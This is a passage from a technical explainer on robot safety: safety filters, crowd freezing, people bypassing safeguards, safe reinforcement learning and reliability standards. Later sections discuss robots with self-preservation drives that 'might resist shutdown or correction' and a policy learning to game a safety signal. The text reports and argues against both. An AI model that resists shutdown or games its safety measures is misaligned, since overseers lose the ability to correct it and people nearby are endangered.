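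One might hope that a policy with such varied training no longer needs the filter. Huang and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on the sponge task by switching the filter off:

| Demonstrations | Collision-free, familiar obstacles | Collision-free, unfamiliar obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Varied paths | 80% | 50% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 65% | 35% |

The filter is still necessary. Oddly, the policy that had practised avoiding obstacles hit them more often, although with 20 runs per condition this could be chance.

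With the filter, the robot had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. If the runs are comparable, this puts the collision rate below about 1.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the filter constrains only the gripper, so it wouldn't keep the arm's elbow away from a person.

### Slowing along the planned path

Another option is to keep the robot on its intended path and change only its speed. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, call this path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS. It works as follows:

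1. The policy outputs a sequence of actions, and the software turns them into one smooth trajectory.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter plans to follow the next short piece of the trajectory and then brake to a stop without leaving the path.
3. It calculates all the space that the robot and the person could occupy in the meantime, allowing for sensor delay and measurement error.
4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the robot continues. If they do, it carries out the last braking plan that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching a person, the filter allows overlap as long as the robot's kinetic energy is low enough.

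Slowing the arm could itself take the policy outside its training data. If the arm passed the middle of the bench at 1.0 m/s in every demonstration, a policy that receives the arm's speed has no training data for that position at 0.2 m/s. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy only camera images and joint angles. The arm's position then appears the same in these inputs at any speed, and when the person moves away, the arm continues from where it was.

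The tests of PACS used a Franka arm, with 30 runs per condition. In the sorting task, the robot picked out red blocks while a person took green ones. In another task, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the third, it put a fork into a mouth, which in the counted trials was a cut-out in a printed face.

| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% |
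| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA (a small VLA) | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% |

Every unfiltered run broke a safety constraint, and no run with PACS did. On the sorting task, only 43 percent of runs succeeded with a CBF filter that steered the arm away from the person, and the successful runs took slightly longer on average, at 35.8 s against 32.6 s. The arm often ended up in positions from which the policy struggled to recover.

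The results were less favourable in simulation, where the policy succeeded 91 percent of the time across three tasks with its usual controller and about 70 percent with PACS, depending slightly on the safety rule. With the CBF filter, it averaged 4 percent. Almost all of the loss with PACS remained when Römer and colleagues turned the braking off, so it came from converting the policy's commands into joint movements.

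### Which approach fits

PACS suits hazards that go away by themselves. If the person leans across the bench for three seconds, the arm arrives about three seconds late and does everything else as planned. If a box is left on the path, the arm waits until somebody moves the box. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work.

InteR-VLA suits stationary hazards, provided the robot has room to go around them and the policy has trained on other routes. The two methods come from overlapping teams, and neither paper compares them directly. A designer could combine them by having the arm first brake along its path, then look for another route if the path is still blocked after a few seconds.

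Slowing down also has limits. A robot that has to throw a part into a bin, or pick one off a moving conveyor, needs to move at a particular speed, so a filter that changes only the timing can still cause a failure.

### Training with the filter in place

A robot that learns by trial and error can practise with its safety filter switched on. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, explain that a policy trained without the filter may keep attempting an unsafe action, so the robot "chatters" as the filter repeatedly overrides it.

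They prove that a good enough filter need not reduce the performance a robot eventually reaches. The proof concerns a perfect filter, which prevents every failure and never changes a safe action. Such a filter leaves every safe policy unaltered, so the robot can still learn the best one. Whatever policy it learns, its filtered actions are safe, so it can't score higher than the best safe policy. The best result with the filter therefore equals the best safe result without it. In simulated benchmark tasks, their robots had no safety violations during training and ended up performing at least as well as robots trained without a filter.

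Real filters are rarely perfect. If a filter forbids some safe actions, the robot can only learn the best behaviour the remaining actions allow. The theorem describes the eventual result of training but puts no limit on how long training takes. Policies trained only on human demonstrations need a further stage of trial and error to benefit.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to four-legged robots playing a touchdown game on a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. They first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter in place. The resulting policy had the highest win rate in simulation against eight other safe-learning methods, and it also played against a person on real hardware. Their proof assumes that the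 filters are perfect and that both players stick to safe moves, so it doesn't cover a reckless human opponent.

### Robots that freeze

Training can't help much if the filter classifies every available action as unsafe. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) describes this as the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless movements.

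If the planner assumes that each person might walk in any direction at 1.6 m/s, then after half a second a person could be anywhere in a circle of about 2 m². In a crowd of 0.55 people per square metre, each person has only 1.8 m² of floor on average, so the circles' combined area is already larger than the floor. Some gaps remain because the circles overlap, but these soon close as the circles grow.

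Better predictions shrink the circles but don't fully solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) notes that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everybody will walk. If people pass in a steady stream, an accurate forecast may contain no gap wide enough for the robot. Someone would probably slow down or step aside if the robot edged forward, but a planner that treats their paths as fixed can't take advantage of that.

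The 2015 experiments tested a planner that does model this cooperation, in 488 runs through dense crowds. At nearly 0.8 people per square metre, it performed about as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so ignoring cooperation is not the safer choice. A planner that only reacted to nearby people was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre.

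A robot's performance can fall well before it stops completely, so a test that counts only complete stops would not detect the drop. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites a threefold drop between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and gives the example of a self-driving car creeping across a junction.

When planning a route, a robot can reasonably expect people to cooperate, but that expectation shouldn't replace the limits on speed and distance. For example, the bench arm might plan on the person withdrawing a hand, as long as it can still stop if the hand stays.

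### Deadlock in narrow passages

A robot can also get stuck among objects that never move. If the arm has to stay 0.2 m from obstacles and its position estimates could be off by 0.1 m, a gap between two boxes must be at least 0.6 m wider than the gripper. The filter stops the arm from entering narrower gaps, even though the gripper might fit through a much smaller one.

Van Dolderen's TU Delft master's thesis, *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (2025), tackles this problem with a method called CALM-CBF. As in ATOM-CBF, the safety margin combines the possible position error with the sensitivity of the CBF condition to position. CALM-CBF uses the values of each for the robot's current surroundings, whereas an ordinary robust filter uses the worst values from the whole workspace. The margin therefore shrinks where the robot's sensors work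 well.

It also has a supervisor that monitors progress. When the robot stalls near an obstacle, the supervisor lowers the speed limit and reduces the margin further by excluding the most extreme sensitivity values. It restores both once the robot has more room.

Van Dolderen simulated a robot 1 m square, with a diagonal of 1.41 m, driving through a series of narrowing gaps:

| Filter | Clearance needed beyond the diagonal | Share of time the filter intervened | Reached the goal |
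|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin everywhere | 0.97 m | 56% | No |
| Local error estimate only | 0.45 m | 31% | No |
| CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 37% | Yes |

The local error estimate accounts for most of the improvement. The narrowest gap was 1.75 m, which is 0.34 m more than the diagonal, so CALM-CBF might be able to handle an even narrower gap.

The supervisor is harder to justify because it reduces the margin when the robot is stuck, and being stuck doesn't show that the position estimate has improved. The worst-case guarantee applies only while the filter uses all of the sensitivity values, so it doesn't hold in the tightest places. Driving slowly makes a collision less severe but doesn't correct the estimate. There were no collisions, but the main comparison had only three runs per filter in each of two environments.

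Sensor noise also limits the benefit. When van Dolderen raised the maximum standard deviation of the position noise from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the robot got stuck again.

### A guarantee against needless intervention

Most guarantees for safety filters limit how often the robot fails. In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) add one that limits how readily the filter intervenes. Their filter works like the predictive filters described earlier, but it looks for an escape by sampling N possible sequences of later commands and intervenes only if none is safe.

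An intervention could be a mistake if safe sequences existed and the sampling missed them. The guarantee states that, with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the sequences the sampler might draw were safe, provided that

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1).

With ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives 757 samples. If a tenth of the sequences were safe, the chance that all 757 samples were unsafe would be 0.9⁷⁵⁷, or about 10⁻³⁵.

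The weakness is that the "share of sequences" depends on which sequences the sampler tends to try. A sampler that tries only left turns will rarely find the safe route on the right, yet the guarantee still holds. Park and colleagues acknowledge this. They compared their sampler, which spreads its samples over several routes, with an older one that concentrates on a single route. At 757 samples, the filter intervened in 4,672 of the tested robot positions with the new sampler and 5,730 with the old one. Taking ten times as many samples with the new sampler only reduced this to 4,549. In one test, the robot reached its goal with the new sampler but deadlocked with the old one, although the guarantee covers both.

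### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Any single score can make a poor filter look good. A robot that never moves has no collisions, and an unfiltered robot may hit something and still finish the job. Intervention rates can also be misleading. In van Dolderen's gap test, the filter with the lowest intervention rate left the robot stuck.

A useful evaluation reports safety, task success and intervention rate from the same runs. It should also give the share of runs that were both safe and successful, because the separate figures don't determine it. If 70 percent of runs are safe and 70 percent are successful, anywhere from 40 to 70 percent could be both.

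The intervention rate is more informative when designers can tell how many interventions were necessary. Park and colleagues could do this in simulation by running the same 100 traffic situations with and without their filter:

| Cars at the junction | Collisions without filter | Situations with an intervention | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 0 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 0 |

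With five cars, at least 23 of the filter's 38 interventions came in situations that would have ended without a collision anyway. That may be acceptable if each intervention delayed a car by half a second, but not if it blocked the junction, so the evaluation should also measure completion time. On a real robot, engineers can't rerun the same moment without the filter, but they can record interventions and replay them in a simulator.

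The time lost to a needless stop also depends on how the robot restarts. If the bench arm pauses for 4 s in 60 of its 200 daily runs, it loses four minutes a day. The 10 false alarms a day calculated earlier would take 20 minutes if a worker had to spend two minutes clearing each one.

### When people disable the limits

People may bypass a limit that gets in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers, asked 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, about machinery in their companies between 2020 and 2022. On average, they estimated that people had bypassed the safeguards on 27.2 percent of machines, including 10 percent where the bypass was permanent. A quarter knew of an accident caused by a bypass.

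According to DGUV, people usually bypass a safeguard when it slows down or prevents a task. The most common occasion was finding and clearing faults, which 63.3 percent of respondents named. About 45 percent said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which workers generally find less obstructive.

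These figures are estimates from volunteers and cover machines of all kinds. They don't show that false alarms lead people to disable a robot's limits. Still, the incentive is much the same, and a software limit may be easier to bypass than a locked door. Someone could raise an alarm threshold or shrink a protective zone in the settings, and the robot would look the same to the person working next to it.

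Telling workers to follow the rules solves only part of the problem. In half of the survey responses, a superior had known about a bypass. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) reports an earlier study in which people had bypassed about 37 percent of protective devices, including many on newer machines. It recommends removing the incentive to bypass them, since people often do so on machines that offer no safe way to set them up or clear a fault. The bench arm could therefore have a mode that limits it to 0.25 m/s while a worker frees a jammed part.

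Developers should also have an official way to relax a limit that proves too strict. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes one such change to its cars' confirmation requests after the San Francisco power cut. If workers can report needless stops and engineers act on the reports, people have less reason to change the settings themselves.

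## Building restraint into the robot's own model and drives

The monitors and filters described so far mostly work outside the nominal controller and don't change its objective. Designers can also change the controller itself so that it proposes fewer dangerous actions. Some researchers penalise unsafe behaviour during training, and others have the robot predict whether it can perform a movement before trying it. A group of neuroscientists would go further and give machines internal needs to regulate.

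### Training a policy to avoid harm

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to collect reward for doing its task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, add a cost for unsafe behaviour and a ceiling on that cost:

maximise J_r(θ), subject to J_c(θ) ≤ b.

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total cost and b the ceiling. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two with a multiplier λ:

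min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r(θ) + λ(J_c(θ) − b).

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, the weight of the penalty for unsafe behaviour. λ rises while the cost is above the ceiling and falls while it is below, so nobody has to guess the weight in advance. In one comparison, every fixed weight that kept the cost under the ceiling gave a lower success rate than the adjusted λ.

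The experiments used a simulated mobile robot with an arm in household scenes. The simulator counted violations, such as colliding in a narrow corner, touching a lit stove or knocking over fragile objects. Zhang and colleagues set the ceiling at 20 percent of the count reached by FLaRe, a method that trains only for the task.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per run, FLaRe | Cost per run, SafeVLA |
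|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find it and pick it up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

Across the three tasks, the cost fell by about 84 percent with no loss of success. SafeVLA also stayed fairly safe when unfamiliar goals and instructions made nearly every run fail, averaging a cost of 2.2 per run compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. The SafeVLA robot often explored for a while and then mostly stopped moving, showing restraint that designers normally get from a monitor and a fallback.

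That restraint depends on the training scenes. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in simple rooms without the staged hazards, its cost on the first task rose from 1.9 to 5.0. The listed hazards also don't include people, so this training wouldn't teach the bench arm to keep its distance from the person.

The ceiling also applies only to the average. An average of one violation per run could come from one violation in every run, or from 99 clean runs and one with 100 violations. *VLSA* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot is running.

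Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, try to reduce the trade-off between task reward and safety during training. They train a critic to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state, much like the reachability value V described earlier. Training improves only the task reward where the critic's estimate is well above zero, and only safety elsewhere. On a simulated wheeled robot, this gave a 54 percent success rate, compared with 33 percent when the same critic supplied an ordinary penalty.

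Across five simulated environments, ShieldVLA averaged 50 percent success, compared with 37 percent for SafeVLA, and cut the cost by more than half. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, so half the runs still missed the goal or involved a violation. An arm that had to reach past a single upright cylinder succeeded in 45 percent of runs. Tayal and Nambi deploy the policy without a filter, but these results are a good reason to keep one. The InteR-VLA results also support keeping a filter, since even policies trained on varied routes hit obstacles once the filter was off. Safety training still helps when there is a filter, because a policy that rarely proposes dangerous actions needs less correction.

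### Policies that don't hold still

A robot should also do nothing when nobody has asked it to act. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on six trained VLA policies in a simulated kitchen, with 200 starting positions. Given an empty instruction, all six started moving in every episode, and five completed some task in 30.5 to 94 percent of episodes.

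The likely reason is that the demonstrations contain no examples of waiting. They begin with an instruction and end when the task is done, and some datasets remove the moments when the robot is still. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six.

Jang and colleagues then retrained one policy, replacing 15 percent of its instructions with blanks, neutral sentences or random letters and setting the target for each to no movement. Across three training runs, the arm never touched anything when given such inputs, but it reliably stayed in place after only one run. It also kept moving when an instruction described something impossible.

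A small check outside the policy did better on meaningless inputs. It compares the actions planned for the given instruction with those planned for an empty one, and holds the arm still if they are nearly the same. This worked on five of the six policies, and the arm moved by a few millimetres at most while held. It seems better to enforce a behaviour as simple as staying still than to rely on a policy to learn it.

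### Predicting what the robot can do

A humanoid can fall because someone asked for a movement beyond its abilities. Valls Mascaró and Lee (2024), in *Know your limits! Optimize the robot's behavior through self-awareness*, trained a network called SAW on 300,000 simulated attempts at human movements. SAW uses the robot's last half-second of motion and the next movement it is supposed to copy to predict whether the robot will fall and how closely it will follow that movement. The system generates 15 variations of the movement and picks the one with the best score.

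SAW predicted falls with 99.29 percent accuracy, but the whole system prevented only 62 percent of them. Valls Mascaró and Lee blame the remaining falls mainly on the variations, which were often jerky, and suggest that 15 variations may be too few. They could have stopped the robot whenever SAW predicted a fall, but they wanted it to keep following the operator's command. The system therefore needs a fallback for when every variation scores badly.

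Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TEXEDO*, generate 32 candidate movements from a written instruction. One network predicts whether the robot's balance controller can execute each candidate, and another scores how well it matches the instruction. In simulation, the results depended on how they used the two scores:

| How the system chooses | Executed successfully | Match to the instruction, as scored by a separate AI model |
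|---|---|---|
| Takes the first candidate | 87.3% | 5.72 |
| Most feasible | 99.0% | 4.92 |
| Best match | 88.5% | 6.11 |
| Best match among the feasible ones | 98.4% | 6.05 |

Choosing movements by feasibility alone favoured overly conservative ones that drifted from the instruction. Using feasibility as a threshold avoided most of this drift. If no candidate passes the threshold, which happened for about 1 percent of instructions, TEXEDO still picks the most feasible one, but a robot near people should stay still instead.

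These predictions cover the robot's own ability but not its surroundings, so a feasible movement can still hit someone. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, makes a similar point about scores that a policy produces for itself. These scores measure how familiar or reliable the behaviour is by the policy's own estimates, not whether the task succeeded.

Prediction can also help a robot replace a bad command without stopping. *GigaBrain-WBC-0.5* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that predicts which commands are plausible on the current terrain and adjusts those that aren't. This is useful on stairs, where an emergency stop may be unsafe.

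### Proposals for internal regulation

In the systems above, engineers decide what counts as unsafe. Neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that a machine should instead have its own survival to protect. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that they based the idea on homeostasis, the way living things keep conditions such as temperature within a viable range. A robot made of soft materials with embedded sensors could detect a cut in its skin and act to repair it. Man and Damasio expect the artificial equivalent of feelings to guide such behaviour, and think a robot concerned with its own survival might find creative solutions to problems its designers hadn't foreseen.

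*Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026) extends the idea to AI models that process text, images and video. It defines "internal embodiment" as the persistent modelling of an agent's own internal state. It suggests that variables such as internal energy, thermal stress and arousal should change over time and alter what the agent finds rewarding. It also proposes tests in which energy and temperature fluctuate and the agent has to keep them stable by resting or seeking "food", even when this conflicts with its task.

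The university's account of the paper, republished as Neuroscience News' *AI Body Gap*, lists different signals: uncertainty, processing load and confidence. A thermometer can measure motor temperature directly, but a robot has to estimate its uncertainty, and the estimate can be low even when the robot is badly wrong. A robot can also be very unsure where a person's hand is while its motors are cool and its battery is full.

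Kadambi and colleagues offer a conceptual proposal and don't build or test a robot controller. Marco Iacoboni, a senior author, says in the university's account that current AI systems have no persistent internal state that regulates their behaviour. That may be fair for chatbots but is less true of robots. An energy tank is a persistent internal variable that limits what the controller may do, and a drone that lands when its battery runs low is regulating its own condition. Monitors also already supply uncertainty signals. The proposal is new mainly in making such variables part of what the agent learns to value.

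### What an implementation would need

To make the bench arm regulate itself in this way, engineers would need a variable to measure, a target range, and a rule that reduces the arm's activity when the variable leaves that range. Motor temperature is the easiest variable to start with. The software could lower the top speed linearly from 1.0 m/s at 70 °C to zero at 90 °C. This would protect the motors, but a cool arm could still move at full speed with a person 0.3 m away.

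A variable that tracks danger to people would be more useful. This variable, s, could start at zero, rise by 0.2 each time the safety filter brakes for a person, and decay with a time constant of 10 minutes. The speed limit would be 1.0 m/s while s is in its target range of 0 to 0.2, and fall linearly above that range to 0.25 m/s at s = 0.8. Three close calls in quick succession would raise s to 0.6 and lower the limit to 0.5 m/s. If the filter did not brake again, the arm would regain its full speed after about 11 minutes.

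An ordinary distance check would restore full speed as soon as the person stepped back. The persistent variable s keeps the arm slow for longer, which makes sense because repeated close calls suggest something has changed, perhaps the person's task or the sensor's accuracy. It should tighten the distance limit rather than replace it, since s is still zero before the first close call.

The rule could instead go into the policy's reward. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an essay on this kind of goal, suggests a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation:

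reward = task reward − w(s − s*)²,

where s* is the target and w a weight. With s* = 0.2 and w = 10, letting s reach 0.8 costs 3.6. If working faster earns an extra 5, the policy learns to accept the close calls. This is a soft constraint again, with the same weakness as a fixed safety penalty.

The squared penalty also applies when s is below s*. That suits temperature or food, where too little is as bad as too much. But at s = 0 the arm would lose 0.4, so it could gain reward by provoking a close call. Setting s* to zero removes this incentive.

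A harder problem is that the policy may learn to keep the signal low without becoming safer. An arm trained to minimise visual uncertainty might point its wrist camera at an empty patch of bench. One trained to minimise s might stay too close to the person, just outside the distance at which the filter brakes. Engineers can make this more difficult by computing the signal from sensors that the policy can't move, such as a fixed camera. They should also track a second measure of danger that isn't used in training, such as the smallest separation recorded by a separate scanner. If s falls during training but the separation doesn't improve, the policy has probably learned to game the signal. In any case, the speed limit should stay outside the policy.

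### Self-preservation, people and shutdown

A drive for self-maintenance can conflict with protecting people. If a care robot's motors overheat while it is lifting a patient, letting go may be the best way to protect the robot. The SafeFall policy described earlier already has a milder version of this problem, because its training penalises damage to the robot but does not account for bystanders.

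Man and Damasio reply that a robot with feelings would not be dangerous as long as it also had empathy. Science News quotes their two proposed rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and calls the idea a bit optimistic.

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani, Damasio and colleagues, 2025) summarises an experiment in which two homeostatic learning agents each had to maintain their own internal state to survive. Agents helped their partner only when their own drive included the partner's deviation from its healthy state. Being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough.

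This supports the claim that linking the agents' needs can produce helpful behaviour, but it counts against the hope that self-maintenance alone will do so, because the researchers had to write the partner's welfare into the objective. A designer could write people's welfare into a robot's objective in the same way, without giving the robot any drive to survive. SafeVLA's cost terms are a simple example of writing a safety requirement into training.

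Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite an "agent-and-pet" experiment that is more favourable to their view. The agent, whose goal was to keep its own future options open, gave up some freedom so the pet could move around more, without being explicitly instructed to help. However, the effect appeared when the agent's model of its own situation included the pet's states, and the experiment is far from showing that a robot would reliably protect a stranger.

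Shutdown is a more direct conflict, because a robot that learns to stay operational has a reason to avoid being switched off. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent "might resist shutdown or correction", but answer that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable ones may accept correction more readily because they share priorities with people. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible harm to become cautious about drastic actions. However, permanent shutdown is also irreversible for the robot, so the same experience could make it resist being switched off. These arguments don't show that a particular robot would let someone turn it off.

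The essay on homeostatic goals makes a better argument. An agent with bounded goals can rest once it has met them, so it has less reason to resist new instructions than an agent that maximises something without limit, which always loses by stopping. This works best for goals that can be completed, such as "make 100 parts". A robot that has to keep its battery charged indefinitely never finishes. The essay lists changing targets, and the balance between being interruptible and getting work done, among the unsolved problems.

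For a robot like the bench arm, designers can avoid most of this by leaving survival out of the objective. The arm can still monitor its temperature and slow down when it overheats. Its emergency stop should bypass the policy, and training should not penalise a stop or count time switched off as a loss.

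## Showing that the limits can be relied on

The 0.68 m separation protects the person at the bench only if the arm stops within 0.3 s whenever they lean in. Calling the arm safe is therefore a claim about every part involved in stopping it. Any of those parts can fail, so a useful claim also has to state how often they might fail.

### What a reliability claim covers

A sensor has to detect the person, a monitor has to determine that they are too close, a computer has to pass on the command, the fallback has to select the right way to stop, and the brakes have to grip. If any of these fails, the arm keeps moving, so the parts' failure rates add up. Their delays also add up, and the table divides the bench arm's 0.1 s delay among them, using illustrative figures.

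| Part | Time allowed | Dangerous failures per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor (a laser scanner) | 40 ms | 3 |
| Monitor | 10 ms | 1 |
| Computer and wiring | 10 ms | 1 |
| Fallback | 10 ms | 1 |
| Brakes starting to grip | 30 ms | 2 |
| Total | 100 ms | 8 |

Adding a radio link that fails 3 times in 10 million hours would raise the total failure rate by more than a third, however good the other parts are.

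A part can also respond correctly but too late. If the scanner takes 80 ms instead of 40, the arm and a walking person get another 0.10 m closer before braking starts, and the required separation rises to 0.78 m. Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a withdrawn authorisation reaches the actuator. This is a good test because it times the chain from the stop command to the motor in one measurement, but engineers still have to time the sensor separately.

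### Dangerous failures per hour

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly when someone needs it. It includes a scanner that stops the arm but not a fence, which protects people without any control system.

A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone, as when the scanner's output sticks at "clear". A broken wire that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance, but it isn't a dangerous failure. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related parts of machine control systems, defines five performance levels by the rate of dangerous failures:

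| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed to show this by testing |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 percent confidence, this chance has to be 5 percent or less, so

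λT ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3.0.

For level d, that means 3 million hours, or about 342 years of continuous running for one robot. If the robot had one dangerous failure during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

Engineers normally calculate the rate instead. They combine suppliers' failure data for each component with the share of faults that self-tests detect, and take account of any redundancy. This works for parts such as relays and brakes, which fail more or less at random and which suppliers have observed in large numbers. The method doesn't cover design errors, such as a wrong threshold in a program, because these cause a failure every time the relevant situation arises. Functional-safety standards try to prevent such errors with rules about how engineers write and check software.

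Learned detectors make this gap much larger. Suppose people approach the bench arm 10 times an hour and a neural network misses one approach in 1,000. The protection then fails about once every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the ceiling for level d, even though every chip is working. To stay below that ceiling, the network would have to miss fewer than one approach in 10 million. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30 million approaches without a miss.

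A performance level on a data sheet therefore needs careful reading. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes an earlier Digit humanoid with a safety controller whose functions meet performance level d. This rating is useful evidence about the controller, but it doesn't show how reliably any connected camera-based detector would find people.

### What 65,000 hours can show

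Agility's humanoids have some of the most extensive working experience any company has reported. Demaitre (2026), in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to go public through SPAC merger*, reported in June that the robots had operated for a total of more than 65,000 hours, and that Agility said they had worked safely and reliably. In September, Crowe (2026) repeated the figure in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, an article about the company's filing with the US financial regulator, and put the number of customer sites at nine. Both articles took the figure from Agility, and neither gives the number of dangerous failures.

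If there were no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.0/65,000, or about 4.6 in 100,000 per hour. This is 46 times the ceiling for level d and would be low enough only for level a.

Even this overstates the case for Digit 5, which has redesigned legs and actuators, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The earlier models also worked behind barriers, where a detector could be stuck at "clear" for months without anyone noticing. For a function that protects people who approach the robot, the number of approaches matters more than the hours of operation.

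A large fleet could collect the hours quickly. In its filing, Agility envisages around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027, which would reach 3 million hours in just over six months if each ran 20 hours a day. But those hours can be combined to support one claim only if the robots' safety-relevant design stays the same. If the company retrains the person detector halfway through, much of the earlier experience no longer applies to the new version.

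### Shared causes of failure

Designers might hope to reach a very low failure rate by multiplying. Suppose the bench arm's learned policy makes a dangerous move in one approach out of 1,000, and its monitor misses one dangerous move in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one unprotected dangerous move in a million approaches. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the policy has failed).

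The last term equals the monitor's ordinary miss rate only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a tenth of the policy's errors occur because glare hides the person from the camera, and the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor then misses all of those errors and one in 1,000 of the others:

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0001.

The true figure is one in 10,000 approaches, which is 100 times the product. Improving the monitor's software would barely help, because the glare alone accounts for nearly all of that figure.

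Multiplying two hourly failure rates gives failures per hour squared, so the calculation also needs the time for which the first fault stays hidden. Suppose two redundant channels each fail once in 100,000 hours on average and are fully tested every 1,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both are down together at a rate of about λ²T, where λ is the failure rate of each channel and T is the time between tests. That is 1 in 10 million per hour. If a tenth of failures affect both channels at once, that adds 1 in a million per hour, which is enough on its own to lose level d. ISO 13849-1 requires designers of redundant systems to score their precautions against shared causes of failure, such as separating cables and using different technologies, and to reach at least 65 points out of 100.

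Shared training data is harder to detect than a shared cable because a hardware inspection would not reveal it. Two networks with separate cameras, power supplies and computers can both miss a kneeling person if the images used to train them showed only people standing.

A different kind of sensor removes many shared causes but rarely all. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) notes that reflections and dust can disrupt perception in factories, and heavy dust could affect a laser scanner as well as a camera. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence one cause at a time. They can also measure it by collecting the policy's errors and counting how many the monitor missed. To show that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 of these errors, they would need about 3,000 errors with none missed.

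### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof can cover situations that no test includes. For example, the bench arm's stopping formula guarantees that the moving arm never touches the person, provided that its figures for braking, delay, walking speed and distance hold. The guarantees for safety filters also depend on assumptions, but on more of them.

Engineers then have to check the assumptions, which is usually easier than waiting for collisions. Suppose the brakes develop a serious weakness once in 100,000 hours, and the arm has to brake hard once every 100 hours. If engineers test the brakes only once a year, a hard stop will nearly always come before the test, so the arm fails to stop in time about once in 100,000 hours. With an automatic test at the start of each 8-hour shift, the chance that a hard stop comes between the weakness developing and the next test is about 4 percent. The rate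 of failed stops falls to one in 2.5 million hours, which is below the ceiling for level d.

But a guarantee covers only the hazards in its model, as the Cruise accident illustrates. The software may also implement the mathematics incorrectly, so testing is still necessary.

### Fault injection

Engineers can also cause faults deliberately and measure how the robot responds. On the bench arm, they might try these:

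| Injected fault | Why it is dangerous | Response to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The camera repeats its last image | The person seems to be standing still | The monitor detects the old timestamp and stops the arm |
| Commands arrive 0.2 s late | The arm needs more room to stop | A lower speed limit or a stop |
| The software has the wrong payload | Braking takes longer than planned | The wrist sensor reveals the error before the arm speeds up |
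| One brake stays open | The arm may sag or coast | The other brakes hold it, and it won't restart |

The repeated image is a particularly good test because the picture itself looks perfect.

The main advantage of fault injection is speed. If a cable breaks once in 100,000 hours, engineers would have to wait about 30 million hours to see 300 breaks, but they can unplug the cable 300 times in a few days. If the arm stops correctly every time, they can be 95 percent confident that the chance of a bad response is below 1 percent. Multiplying that by the cable's failure rate gives a rate of dangerous failures from this cause below 1 in 10 million per hour.

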